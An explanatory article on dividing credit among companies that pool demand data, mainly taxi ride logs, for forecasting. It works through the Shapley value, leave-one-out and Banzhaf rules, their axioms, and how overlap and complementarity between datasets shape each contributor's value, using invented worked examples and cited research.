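# Sharing the credit when companies pool data to forecast demand: the Shapley value, and when pooling helps or harms

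## What does it mean for companies to pool demand data?

Companies that serve the same market pool their demand data when they combine their records to forecast demand across the whole market. For example, several taxi companies in one city might each keep a log of the time and place of every pickup they make. Each company would like to know how many people will want a taxi tomorrow, by hour and district, so that it can send drivers to the right streets before the calls come in. But a company's log covers only the passengers it carried. The combined logs cover far more of the market, so a forecast based on them may be better than any company could make alone. The companies then have to agree on how much each log was worth.

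Other industries face the same question. *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes hospitals that combine patient records to predict the course of diabetes, farmers who combine sensor readings to model crop yields, and property agencies that combine sales data to predict prices. Much of the research borrows from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of how a group can divide what its members produce together. Its best-known method is the Shapley value, which averages what a member adds to the group across every order in which the members could have joined.

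### From ride logs to a forecast

A forecasting model uses past demand to predict future demand. Analysts fit it to past records, called the training data, by adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, until its output closely matches those records. Preparing taxi data mostly means dividing the map into areas and the day into time slots, then counting the rides in each area during each slot. In *Privacy-Preserving Taxi-Demand Prediction Using Federated Learning*, Goto, Matsumoto and colleagues (2023) used one-kilometre squares and one-hour slots for the trips of 16 taxi providers in Japan.

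A model can fit its training data closely and still predict badly, so analysts test it on records they held back. For a forecast, these records normally come from a later period, called the test period. The main study of pooling among taxi companies is *Computing the Relative Value of Spatio-Temporal Data* (2020), by Azcoitia, Paraschiv and Laoutaris. In one experiment, they fitted a model to six weeks of Chicago rides, from 4 March to 14 April 2019, and compared its forecast with the rides of the following two weeks.

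Forecast accuracy measures how well a forecast matches what happened in the test period, and it can be computed in many ways. Goto and colleagues predicted one of four levels of demand (none, low, medium or high) for each square and hour, and counted how often the model was right. Some levels were much more common than others, so a model could score well by always guessing a common one. They therefore also calculated the accuracy for each level and averaged the four results. Azcoitia and colleagues mainly used cosine similarity, which compares the shape of two demand curves and ignores their height, so a forecast of exactly half the true demand in every hour gets a perfect score. This suits a company with a tenth of the market, which may be able to tell from its log when demand peaks but not how high total demand goes.

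A company's log is a sample of the market, and it can be too small or unrepresentative. With three or four rides an hour in a district, random variation hides the pattern, and more records help. The sample may be unrepresentative because the company's drivers favour certain districts or shifts, or because its customers are mostly business travellers, and more records of the same kind don't correct that. Azcoitia and colleagues report that in one Chicago district in 2019, a single company carried 49% of the rides, while six of the 16 contributors they studied carried less than 1% each.

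Even the companies' combined logs understate true demand, because they record only rides that took place and omit passengers who gave up waiting. The City of Chicago's *Taxi Trips (2024-)* (2024), a public file of the rides that companies report to the city as their regulator, is also missing some trips that were never reported, though the city believes that most are included.

### Contributors, coalitions and their value

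A contributor is a company, or sometimes a single driver, that supplies data to the pool. A coalition is any subset of the contributors, including none or all of them, and the full pool is all the contributors' data combined. Three contributors can form eight coalitions, and 16 can form 65,536.

The value function v(S), which some authors call a utility function or characteristic function, gives each coalition S a number. In forecasting, that number is usually the accuracy of a model trained only on data from members of S. Azcoitia and colleagues tested every coalition's model against the rides of all companies in the test period, including those outside the coalition, because they aimed to predict the whole market. A contributor's stand-alone forecast uses only its own data. Its marginal contribution to a coalition S is the change in v when it joins, which is v(S with the contributor) minus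 v(S).

An invented city with three companies illustrates these terms. Companies A and B each log 45,000 rides, mainly in the centre, and company C logs 10,000, mainly in the outer districts. Forecast accuracy runs from 0 to 100, and the empty coalition, which has no data, scores 0 by convention.

| Coalition | Accuracy of its forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A | 70 |
| B | 70 |
| C | 30 |
| A and B | 72 |
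| A and C | 85 |
| B and C | 85 |
| A, B and C (full pool) | 86 |

Company A's marginal contribution is 70 if it starts the pool, 55 if it joins C, 2 if it joins B, and 1 if it joins both. A's log is the same in every case, but it contributes much less when B is in the pool because B's rides already contain most of what A's rides could add.

The value of a log also depends on which forecast the companies use it for. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, stress that a dataset has no universal value, because its worth depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure, and the rest of the training data. C's log would be worth much more in a forecast for the outer districts alone.

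### What the companies combine

In the taxi case, contributors pool raw records. Every log has the same columns (time, place), so pooling adds rows. One party then holds all the records, which is often the obstacle. Ozeki, Yonekura and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserved Taxi Demand Prediction System Utilizing Distributed Data*, explain that taxi data stay scattered because operations spread over a wide area, many independent companies run them, and privacy law restricts what they may share, since a trip record can reveal where a person lives, works or sees a doctor.

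Contributors can also pool different variables about the same people or events, which adds columns to the data. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, give the example of online retailers who hold complementary information about what users browse and what they buy. The retailers need a way to match their records, such as a shared customer identifier. Taxi companies could similarly add a calendar of concerts and football matches to their ride data, matching by hour and district. A contributor of this kind may have no forecast of its own. Nobody can predict taxi rides from a concert calendar without data on past rides, but the calendar may improve a forecast that already uses that data.

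Federated learning is a way to train a joint model without moving the records. Goto and colleagues used its standard form, which runs in rounds:

1. A central server sends the current model to the contributors, or to some of them.
2. Each contributor adjusts the model's parameters to fit its own records.
3. Each sends the adjusted parameters, but no records, back to the server.
4. The server averages the parameters, giving more weight to contributors with more records, and the next round begins.

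The accuracy lost this way varies. Goto and colleagues report a loss of less than 1% compared with a single model that had all the trips in one place. Their detailed results list gaps of 0.096 in accuracy and 0.310 in accuracy averaged over the four levels, without units, and these figures are consistent with the reported loss only if they are percentage points. Tziorvas, Tritsarolis and Theodoridis (2026), in *Bikelution*, found larger losses in forecasts of shared-bicycle demand. For forecasts one hour ahead, replacing pooled records with federated training raised the average error for arriving bikes from 2.07 to 2.25 bikes in New York and from 1.27 to 1.56 in Chicago. Pooled records gave better results on almost every measure, though one of the four, a percentage-style error, was lower with federated training in New York.

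Even if each company keeps its own records, they are not fully private. Ozeki and colleagues describe how an attacker can query a trained model many times and infer from the confidence of its predictions whether a particular person's rides were in the training data.

Federated learning is still uncommon between organisations. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people with experience of such projects at hospitals, banks, research laboratories and software firms. The obstacles these people described often concerned trust, privacy law and persuading organisations to take part. Companies that use federated learning still have to decide how to share the credit, and v(S) becomes the accuracy of the model that the members of S would train together.

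### Selling the forecast or using it

Many companies can use the same data at the same time, unlike a garage or a stock of spare cars, so economists call data nonrival. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, argue that society may gain when many firms use the same data, but that firms may hoard it for fear that competitors will displace them. Firms can often keep their data to themselves. Stiglich, Sharp and Keller (2023), in *Understanding the social and economic value of sharing data*, a report for the Open Data Institute, give the example of ride-hailing platforms, which can withhold trip records that nobody else can produce. Chicago's taxi logs are open to researchers only because the city collects and publishes them.

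Because copying a forecast costs almost nothing, the companies in a pool can use theirs in two different ways, and each raises its own problem of how to share the credit.

Companies that pool their demand data can sell a forecast of the whole market. If a scooter firm or a city planner pays $100,000 for it, for example, the companies must divide the full $100,000 among themselves, so a larger share for one leaves less for the others.

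The companies can also use the forecast themselves. In that case there may be no money to divide, and every company can have a full copy, but the gains are unequal. In the invented city, the full pool lifts C's forecast by 56 points, from 30 to 86, and A's by only 16, from 70 to 86. A may reasonably ask what it gets for helping C so much. C could pay A, but Sim and colleagues note that hospitals or small firms with valuable data may lack the funds for payments, and that they mostly want a better model anyway.

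Their scheme rewards contributors with models instead of money. The company that contributed most receives the model trained on the full pool. Others receive weaker versions, which the organiser makes by adding random noise to the training data. With a well-chosen setting, no company receives a worse model than it could build alone. The values of these models can add up to more than the value of the full pool, which could not happen if the companies were dividing a sum of money. This fairness is wasteful, because some companies get a poorer forecast even though giving them a copy of the best model would cost nothing.

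### Two simple rules for credit

The simplest way to assign credit is by volume, in proportion to the number of records each contributor supplied. The calculation is easy to check and doesn't require training a model. Some marketplaces for marketing data set prices this way, according to Azcoitia and colleagues. Volume can also be the standard in federated projects, where Kuo and colleagues list requiring every member to bring a similar quantity of training data as one remedy for unequal contributions.

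In the invented city, splitting the sale by volume would give A and B $45,000 each and C $10,000. But once A is in the pool, B's 45,000 rides add 2 points of accuracy and C's 10,000 rides add 15. A split by volume treats every ride as equally informative, including the thousandth ride from the same taxi rank on a Friday evening. It also lets a contributor increase its share by copying its own records, as Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*.

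The leave-one-out rule is based on accuracy instead. A contributor's leave-one-out value is the fall in v when its data is removed, or v(full pool) minus v(full pool without the contributor). Computing it takes only one extra model per contributor, and analysts already use it to clean datasets by removing records whose absence improves the result. The rule works well for estimating what the pool would lose if one company left.

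Leave-one-out can work badly as a rule for sharing money. In the invented city, A's leave-one-out value is 1 because B can stand in for it, and B's is 1 because A can stand in for B. C's is 14. The three values add up to 16, but the full pool is worth 86, so the companies would have to scale them up to divide the $100,000. C would then receive $87,500, and A and B $6,250 each. But if A and B both left, accuracy would fall from 86 to 30. Leave-one-out doesn't measure their combined contribution because it removes only one company at a time.

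## How does the Shapley value divide the credit?

Unlike leave-one-out, the Shapley value also counts what a company would add to groups smaller than the full pool. The calculation adds companies to the pool one at a time and credits each with the change in accuracy when it joins. A company that joins early often gets more credit, because few others have yet supplied similar data. To remove the effect of joining order, the calculation averages each company's credit over every possible order.

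The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed this rule in a 1953 paper, "A Value for n-Person Games", to divide the winnings of any group that cooperates. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, applied it to small invented markets. In one of them, each trader owns a single glove and a matching pair sells for a dollar. If one trader has a right-hand glove and two have left-hand gloves, the right-hand owner gets about 67 cents and the others about 17 cents each. Under leave-one-out, both left-hand owners would get nothing, because either can replace the other. The Shapley value gives them some credit because the right-hand glove is worthless unless one of them takes part.

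### The formula

For a pool of n contributors, the Shapley value φ(i) of contributor i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, including the empty one. |S| is the number of members of S, and the exclamation mark means factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6).

The right-hand bracket is i's marginal contribution to S. The left-hand bracket is the fraction of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Those members can join in |S|! orders, the contributors after i can join in (n − |S| − 1)! orders, and there are n! orders in all.

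In a pool of three, a company joins first in a third of the orders, second in a third and last in a third. The Shapley value therefore gives a weight of 1/3 to its stand-alone accuracy, 1/6 to its contribution to each of the other two companies alone, and 1/3 to its contribution to the pair. In a pool of n companies, each possible number of earlier arrivals gets the same total weight, 1/n.

### A worked example

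Another invented city has three new companies. A drives by day, B by night, and C round the clock. In this example, accuracy runs from 0 to 1.

| Coalition | Accuracy of its forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A | 0.50 |
| B | 0.40 |
| C | 0.90 |
| A and B | 0.95 |
| A and C | 0.93 |
| B and C | 0.80 |
| A, B and C (full pool) | 0.96 |

The companies can join in six orders. If A joins first, it adds 0.50. If B joins next, accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.95, so B adds 0.45, and C then adds the last 0.01. The other five orders work the same way.

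| Joining order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| A, C, B | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| B, A, C | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| B, C, A | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C, A, B | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| C, B, A | 0.16 | −0.10 | 0.90 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.317 | 0.202 | 0.442 |
| Leave-one-out value | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

In every order the three contributions add up to 0.96, the accuracy of the full pool, so the averages do too, apart from rounding.

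B's one negative contribution comes in the order C, B, A. C's forecast alone scores 0.90, and adding B's night rides lowers the score to 0.80. This could happen if the combined records contained too many night rides for the model to fit the day well. A's day rides then raise the score to 0.96, so A earns 0.16 in this order, partly for reversing the drop that B caused. A earns only 0.03 when it joins C before B does.

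Si and Pei (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanation of Shapley Value in Data Coalitions*, avoid negative contributions by assuming that whoever uses the data will leave out records that make the result worse. An analyst with the logs of B and C could then train on C's alone and score 0.90. Changing that one entry in the table of accuracies makes the Shapley values 0.283 for A, 0.218 for B and 0.458 for C. This lowers A's share by about a tenth, even though nobody intends to pool only B's and C's data.

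Leave-one-out and the Shapley value disagree most about C. C has the best data by a wide margin, and the Shapley value ranks it first. Leave-one-out ranks it last, because A and B together cover both day and night and reach 0.95 without C. Leave-one-out counts only what a company adds when it joins last. C adds 0.01 then, but it adds 0.90 when it joins first and 0.40 or 0.43 when it joins second.

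As in the earlier city, the leave-one-out values sum to much less than the pool's accuracy, only 0.20 out of 0.96, because the other two companies' data already provide most of the accuracy before the last company joins. If the three companies sold their forecast for $100,000 and split the money in proportion to their leave-one-out values, A would receive $80,000, B $15,000 and C $5,000. If they split it in proportion to their Shapley values, A would receive about $33,000, B $21,000 and C $46,000.

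The rule also gives a more moderate split for the earlier city, where A and B had interchangeable logs from the centre and C covered the outer districts. The Shapley values are 33.2 points each for A and B and 19.7 for C, so A and B would each receive $38,566 of the $100,000 and C would receive $22,868. Leave-one-out gave C $87,500, and a split by volume gave it $10,000.

### Four axioms, one rule

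Averaging over orders is one of several rules that seem reasonable. The usual argument for the Shapley value is a proof that it is the only rule that meets four requirements, called axioms.

Efficiency means that the companies' shares add up to v(full pool), everything the pool achieves. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, call this group rationality, reasoning that a rational group would expect to distribute everything its cooperation yields.

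Symmetry means that two contributors get equal shares if they add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them. A large brand therefore gets no more than an unknown firm whose log is just as useful.

Under the null player axiom, a contributor that never changes the accuracy of any coalition gets zero. A company that supplies blank records gets nothing, whatever it spent on collecting them. But a company whose log exactly duplicates A's would still get a share, because it adds something whenever it joins before A.

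Additivity means that if v is the sum of two value functions, each contributor's share under v must be the sum of its shares under the two. Companies that sell one forecast to a scooter firm and another to a city planner can therefore calculate the shares for each sale separately, and the totals will match those from a single calculation covering both.

The proof that only one rule satisfies the axioms splits v into pieces, one for each coalition T. Each piece, positive or negative, appears only when all of T's members are in the pool. In the worked example, A scores 0.50 alone, B scores 0.40 alone, and together they score 0.95, so 0.05 appears only when both are present. The null player axiom gives C nothing from this piece. Symmetry gives A and B equal parts, and efficiency makes the parts add up to 0.05, so each gets 0.025. The same reasoning determines how every other piece is divided.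 By additivity, a company's total share is the sum of its parts, so the axioms allow only one rule.

This proof relies on imaginary games, although the companies have only one pool and one v. Neyman's *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (1989) shows that it is enough to apply the axioms to the game itself, its subgames (what remains if only some of the players take part), and sums and differences of these.

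### From game theory to training data

Two groups brought the Shapley value to machine-learning data in 2019. Others had already used it to price personal information, but under simplified assumptions that made it easy to calculate. Jia and colleagues were building a system with a large American hospital, in which patients would submit medical records to a data market, analysts would pay to train models on them, and the payments would go back to the patients. The researchers treated each patient as a player and the trained model's performance as v, and they developed faster ways to estimate the shares.

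Ghorbani and Zou mostly valued individual records, but one of their experiments resembles a pool of companies. They used medical data from 22 health centres across the UK to predict who would later develop cancer, and calculated a Shapley value for each centre. In the colon cancer forecast, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value. Older people in the whole dataset were more likely to develop the disease, but Nottingham's records showed no significant age difference between patients who did and patients who didn't. Ghorbani and Zou suspected that discrepancies like this caused the negative value. They also cautioned that they were not proposing to pay people exactly what the formula gave.

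Their justification of the rule contained a slip. They claimed that only the Shapley value, up to a constant factor, meets three conditions (null player, symmetry and additivity), and that leave-one-out fails them. Leave-one-out meets all three, because it gives nothing to a contributor that changes nothing, treats interchangeable contributors alike, and adds up across value functions. *Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2021) later described the whole family of rules that meet these conditions, known as semivalues, which includes leave-one-out. A further condition, efficiency, singles out the Shapley value within this family.

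### Giving up efficiency: the Banzhaf value

Kwon and Zou consider efficiency unnecessary in machine learning. An analyst who wants to find mislabelled records needs only to rank them by value, and multiplying every value by ten doesn't change the ranking. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, add that v is usually an accuracy score with no direct link to money, so there is no reason for the values to add up to it.

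Whether the case against efficiency, the rule that shares must add up to the total, applies to taxi companies depends on what they want the shares for. *A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the uses of the Shapley value into pricing, selecting data, weighting it, and explaining results. The case against efficiency is strong for selecting data. But companies dividing the proceeds of a sale are pricing, so their shares have to add up to those proceeds.

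Wang and Jia recommend the Banzhaf value, a rule from the 1960s that keeps the other three axioms and gives up efficiency. A contributor's Banzhaf value is the plain average of its marginal contributions to all the coalitions it could join, with every coalition counted equally:

β(i) = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum again runs over all 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions S without i. In the worked example, A adds 0.50 to the empty coalition, 0.55 to B, 0.03 to C, and 0.16 to B and C together, for an average of 0.31. B's Banzhaf value is 0.195 and C's is 0.435. The three values sum to 0.94, slightly less than the pool's 0.96.

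Wang and Jia argue for the Banzhaf value mainly because it is stable. Training a neural network involves random choices, so the same data can produce slightly different accuracies each time. The researchers valued a set of images five times, changing only the random numbers used in training. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, the average agreement between runs was about 0.86 for the Banzhaf value, 0.04 for the Shapley value and 0.001 for leave-one-out. The Shapley value gives heavy weight to a few coalitions, such as the empty one, so an error in one of their scores affects the result more. The Banzhaf value's advantage should be smaller in a pool of companies, because a company's whole log changes a model's accuracy much more than a single image does, and random variation is less likely to hide its effect.

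The companies could rescale the Banzhaf values to match the sale price. For the $100,000 sale, this would give A about $33,000, B $20,700 and C $46,300, which is close to the Shapley split. But the rescaled rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom, so by the uniqueness proof it must break additivity. The companies could then get different totals if they calculated the shares sale by sale instead of all at once, and each would prefer whichever method paid it more.

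The two rules can also differ more when there are more contributors. In a pool of 16, like the one that Azcoitia and colleagues studied in Chicago, each company could join 32,768 coalitions, and about 39% of them have seven or eight members. The Banzhaf value therefore depends mostly on medium-sized coalitions. It gives a company's stand-alone forecast a weight of 1/32,768, compared with 1/16 under the Shapley value.

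### Should every order count equally?

Some joining orders may make no sense for a particular pool. For example, a concert calendar gets zero in every order where it joins before any ride log, which lowers its average. If one company built the pool and invited the others, orders that start with a different company may also make no sense.

*Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) proposes dropping the symmetry axiom when valuing training data, so that some joining orders can count more than others. Suppose C founded the pool in the worked example, and only the two joining orders that begin with C count. C's share rises from 0.442 to 0.90, A's falls from 0.317 to 0.095, and B's falls from 0.202 to −0.035. The shares still add up to 0.96, but B would have to pay to take part.

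Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, discuss a similar proposal for explaining a model's predictions, which counts only orders in which causes come before their effects. They consider the method's sensitivity to such prior knowledge a serious limitation. The problem is worse among companies, because each has a financial interest in which orders count. Weighting all orders equally is at least a default that doesn't single out any company for favour.

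Another complaint is about how the Shapley value weights coalitions of different sizes. Kwon and Zou took sets of 200 records, 10% of them mislabelled, and measured how much each record contributed to coalitions of different sizes. The contributions of correct and mislabelled records differed clearly in small coalitions but were indistinguishable in coalitions of more than about 150 records. Their rule, Beta Shapley, can therefore give more weight to small coalitions.

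A buyer of the taxi forecast might want the opposite, because it pays for the full pool's forecast and will never see B's own forecast, which has an accuracy of 0.40. Under the Shapley value, C's stand-alone accuracy supplies 0.30 of C's share of 0.442, although the buyer isn't purchasing C's forecast alone. Shapley's 1967 paper contains a reason to count stand-alone accuracy anyway. In it, v(S) is what the members of S could be sure of winning by themselves, whatever the others did. If C could sell its own forecast for nearly as much as the pool's, its share should reflect that.

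### Is additivity a matter of fairness?

Efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom are easy to defend to company directors. Additivity is harder to defend, and Kumar and colleagues quote game theorists who call it mathematically convenient. Its defenders in machine learning point to its practical use. Many performance measures are sums over separate test cases, and *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) notes that linearity, a slightly stronger form of additivity, lets analysts value data for each test case and add up the results. A taxi pool that measured its total error could tell each company how much it had contributed to the forecast for each district and hour.

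This doesn't work with every measure. Azcoitia and colleagues mainly used cosine similarity, and the similarity over a day isn't the sum of the 24 hourly similarities, so additivity doesn't give an hourly breakdown.

Companies that find additivity unconvincing can derive the Shapley value without it. The Shapley value is the only rule that is efficient and symmetric and makes a contributor's share depend only on its own marginal contributions. In a data pool, this last condition is easier to justify than additivity. If A's log adds as much to every coalition as it did last year, A's share should stay the same, even if the other companies have become more or less useful to one another. Rescaled Banzhaf and leave-one-out values break this condition because the scaling factor depends on everyone's contributions.

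These axioms apply only after the companies have agreed on v, and they don't help the companies choose it. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) argues that small, reasonable changes to v can substantially shift the values under every rule in the semivalue family. Shapley's theory also assumed that v was in money or something else that players could transfer freely to one another, but accuracy can't be transferred this way.

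Suppose the buyer in the worked example pays $100,000 for any forecast with an accuracy of at least 0.90, and nothing for a worse one. C alone, A and B, A and C, and the full pool would each earn $100,000, while B and C together, at 0.80, would earn nothing. With v in dollars, the Shapley value gives A $50,000, C $50,000 and B nothing. B gets nothing because its log makes an unsaleable forecast saleable in the order A, B, C, but makes a saleable one unsaleable in the order C, B, A, and the two effects cancel out. With v as accuracy, the same logs and the same rule gave B $21,000.

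## How do overlap and complementarity set the value of a pool?

In both invented cities, the companies' leave-one-out values add up to far less than the accuracy of the full pool because the logs overlap. This redundancy means that together they add less than the sum of what each adds alone. Datasets can also be complementary, adding more together than the sum of what each adds alone. In the second city, A's day rides scored 0.50 and B's night rides 0.40, but the two together scored 0.95. A real pool usually contains some redundancy and some complementarity, and the balance between them determines how much a new contributor adds.

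### Why overlapping logs add so little

Suppose n companies each estimate the same quantity, such as tomorrow's demand in the centre, and pool their estimates by averaging them. Each estimate's error is zero on average and has variance s², the average squared error. Any two companies' errors have correlation r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are the same.

The variance of the averaged error is a sum of n² terms, one for each ordered pair of companies, divided by n². In n of these terms a company pairs with itself, and each equals s². The other n(n − 1) terms pair two different companies, and each equals r·s². So

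variance of the average = [n·s² + n(n − 1)·r·s²] / n² = s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

*Hear Both Sides* (2026), a paper on debates between AI agents, gives the same derivation and notes that r can stand for the average correlation when correlations differ between pairs.

With five companies, the variance falls to 0.2s² if r = 0, but only to 0.6s² if r = 0.5. The formula can also be written as s²[r + (1 − r)/n]. Only the second term shrinks as companies join, so the variance never falls below r·s².

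| Companies | Variance if r = 0 | Variance if r = 0.5 | Independent companies that would do as well as the r = 0.5 group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00s² | 1.00s² | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50s² | 0.75s² | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.20s² | 0.60s² | 1.67 |
| 16 | 0.06s² | 0.53s² | 1.88 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.50s² | 2.00 |

The last column is n / [1 + (n − 1)r], which *Decision System Engineering* (2026) uses to convert a committee of like-minded judges into an equivalent number of independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones and called the upper limits "remarkably low". The gain from each additional company also shrinks fast. By a formula in *Diversification Across Predictors* (2026), a paper on forecasting stock returns, adding a source to a pool of n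 lowers the variance by s²(1 − r) / [n(n + 1)]. At r = 0.5, the second company removes 0.25s² and the sixth removes 0.017s².

Taxi companies' errors are correlated partly because the companies share customers. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) models AI forecasters who read partly the same documents. Each document adds its own independent error to every forecaster who reads it, and a forecaster's error is the average over the documents it read. The model also applies to taxis if customers replace documents, since each customer's habits differ from the market's. For two logs of equal size, the correlation r between their errors is the fraction of customers they share. If half of each company's customers also ride with every other company, r is 0.5, and five companies are worth fewer than two independent ones.

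Companies' data also overlap when they serve the same event. Azcoitia and colleagues traced a poor forecast for one busy Chicago district largely to a James Bay concert on 19 March 2019, which caused a spike in rides that evening. Every company that drove the crowd home would have the same spike in its log, so pooling the logs doesn't remove it.

The formula describes an average of separate estimates, while taxi companies usually pool records and train one model. These are equivalent only in simple cases, such as when the forecast is itself an average of past rides and the logs are equally large. Gains also diminish in real forecasts. Azcoitia and colleagues found that seven Chicago taxi drivers, chosen at random from 4,968, were enough on average to reconstruct the shape of citywide demand with 95% accuracy, so all the other drivers together could add at most five points.

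### Forecasts that need several companies

Logs complement each other when each covers a part of the market that the other misses. Azcoitia and colleagues give the example of one company that drives only by day and another that drives only by night, which can reconstruct a full day's demand only by combining their logs. Logs from companies that work in different districts can also complement each other if the buyer wants a forecast for the whole city.

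Contributors that hold different variables may complement each other more strongly. *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson, 2023) mentions hotels that could use airline data to anticipate demand. An airline's bookings show how many people will arrive, and a hotel's own records show what share of arrivals it usually attracts, so the hotel needs both to predict its bookings from arrivals.

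In the extreme case of complementarity, each dataset is worthless alone but valuable together with the other. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) contains an example that amounts to two experts who each see one coin toss and want to predict whether the two coins differ. Either expert alone can do no better than a 50% forecast, but together they know the answer. If both had seen the same coin and wanted to predict that coin, the second expert would add nothing to the first.

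*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) illustrates both overlap and complementarity with a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella. A barometer reading is worth less to someone who has already seen the clouds, because both are signs of the same weather. Temperature and dew point (the temperature at which the air's moisture starts to condense) are each a weak guide to rain on their own, but rain is likely when the two are close together, so the commuter needs both.

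### Submodular and supermodular value

A value function is submodular if a contributor's marginal contribution never grows as the coalition it joins gets larger. In symbols, for every coalition S contained in a larger coalition T, and every contributor i outside T,

v(S with i) − v(S) ≥ v(T with i) − v(T)

A value function is supermodular if the inequality is reversed, so that a contributor's marginal contribution never shrinks as the pool grows. Submodularity means that redundancy holds throughout the pool, and supermodularity means that complementarity does.

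The first invented city is submodular, because each company adds less as the coalition it joins grows. The second city is neither submodular nor supermodular. A adds 0.50 alone and 0.55 when it joins B, which breaks the submodular condition, but only 0.03 when it joins C, which breaks the supermodular one.

The distinction matters to existing members when a new company joins. Akrami and Ray Chaudhury (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Fair and Stable Data Exchange* that when others supply more data, a contributor's Shapley value never rises if the pool's value is submodular and never falls if it is supermodular. Shares can fall steeply, as in the first city. If only A and C pool, accuracy is 85, and their Shapley values are 62.5 and 22.5. When B joins, accuracy rises by only one point, to 86, but B's Shapley value is 33.2. The other 32.2 points come from A, which drops to 33.2, and C, which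 drops to 19.7.

The difference between submodular and supermodular value also matters to a buyer who wants the best set of datasets within a budget, a problem Chen and Waggoner study. If value is submodular, fast methods can always find a set worth at least 63% of the best possible one. But if value is supermodular, no fast method can guarantee any fraction of the best, because a set may look worthless until the buyer adds the last dataset.

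### Measuring how two companies interact

Most pools are mixed, so it helps to measure each pair separately. For companies i and j and a coalition S that contains neither, the interaction is

v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

This is how much j's presence changes i's marginal contribution to S, or equally how much i's presence changes j's. The pairwise Shapley interaction index averages it over coalitions:

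I(i, j) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × [ v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S without i and j. As in the Shapley value, the weights give every size of S the same total weight. According to Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, Guillermo Owen defined the index and Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it twenty years later. A positive index indicates complementarity and a negative one redundancy.

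With three companies there are only two coalitions to consider for each pair, the empty one and the third company, and each has a weight of one half. In the second city:

| Pair | Without the third company | With the third company | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 − 0.50 − 0.40 + 0 = +0.05 | 0.96 − 0.93 − 0.80 + 0.90 = +0.13 | +0.09 |
| A and C | 0.93 − 0.50 − 0.90 + 0 = −0.47 | 0.96 − 0.95 − 0.80 + 0.40 = −0.39 | −0.43 |
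| B and C | 0.80 − 0.40 − 0.90 + 0 = −0.50 | 0.96 − 0.95 − 0.93 + 0.50 = −0.42 | −0.46 |

A's day rides and B's night rides complement each other, while C's log overlaps heavily with both. A's average marginal contribution rises from 0.265 without B to 0.355 with B, a gain of 0.09, but falls from 0.525 without C to 0.095 with C.

The index for A and B is +0.09 partly because of C. A's rides offset the harm that B's rides do to C's forecast, and the index counts this as cooperation. If an analyst left out the harmful records, the index would fall to +0.04.

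The scale of accuracy also affects the index. Two companies that each score 0.97 alone can't score 1.94 together, so they must count as redundant even if their logs have nothing in common. If the companies could score 0.30 without any logs, by assuming that demand never changes, v for the empty coalition would be 0.30 and every index in the table would rise by 0.15. A and B would then look much more complementary, and the other pairs less redundant.

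The interaction index helps diagnose overlap and complementarity, but it is not a way to divide money. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, point out that the companies' Shapley values already add up to the value of the pool, so any payments for interactions would have to sum to zero. Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, derived the index from axioms like Shapley's, plus one that links the interaction of a group to that of smaller groups. Tsai and colleagues consider this extra axiom much less natural than the original ones.

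### When leave-one-out pays too little, and when it pays too much

In a pool of n companies, a company's Shapley value is the average of n figures, one for each coalition size from 0 to n − 1. Each figure is the average amount the company adds when it joins a coalition of that size. Leave-one-out uses only the figure for size n − 1.

Leave-one-out gives each contributor its marginal contribution when it joins the pool last, while the Shapley value averages its marginal contributions over all joining orders. Under redundancy (submodular value), the last contribution is the smallest, so leave-one-out gives each contributor no more than its Shapley value. Under complementarity (supermodular value), the last contribution is the largest, so leave-one-out gives each contributor no less. Because Shapley values add up to the value of the pool, leave-one-out values add up to no more than that under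 redundancy and no less under complementarity.

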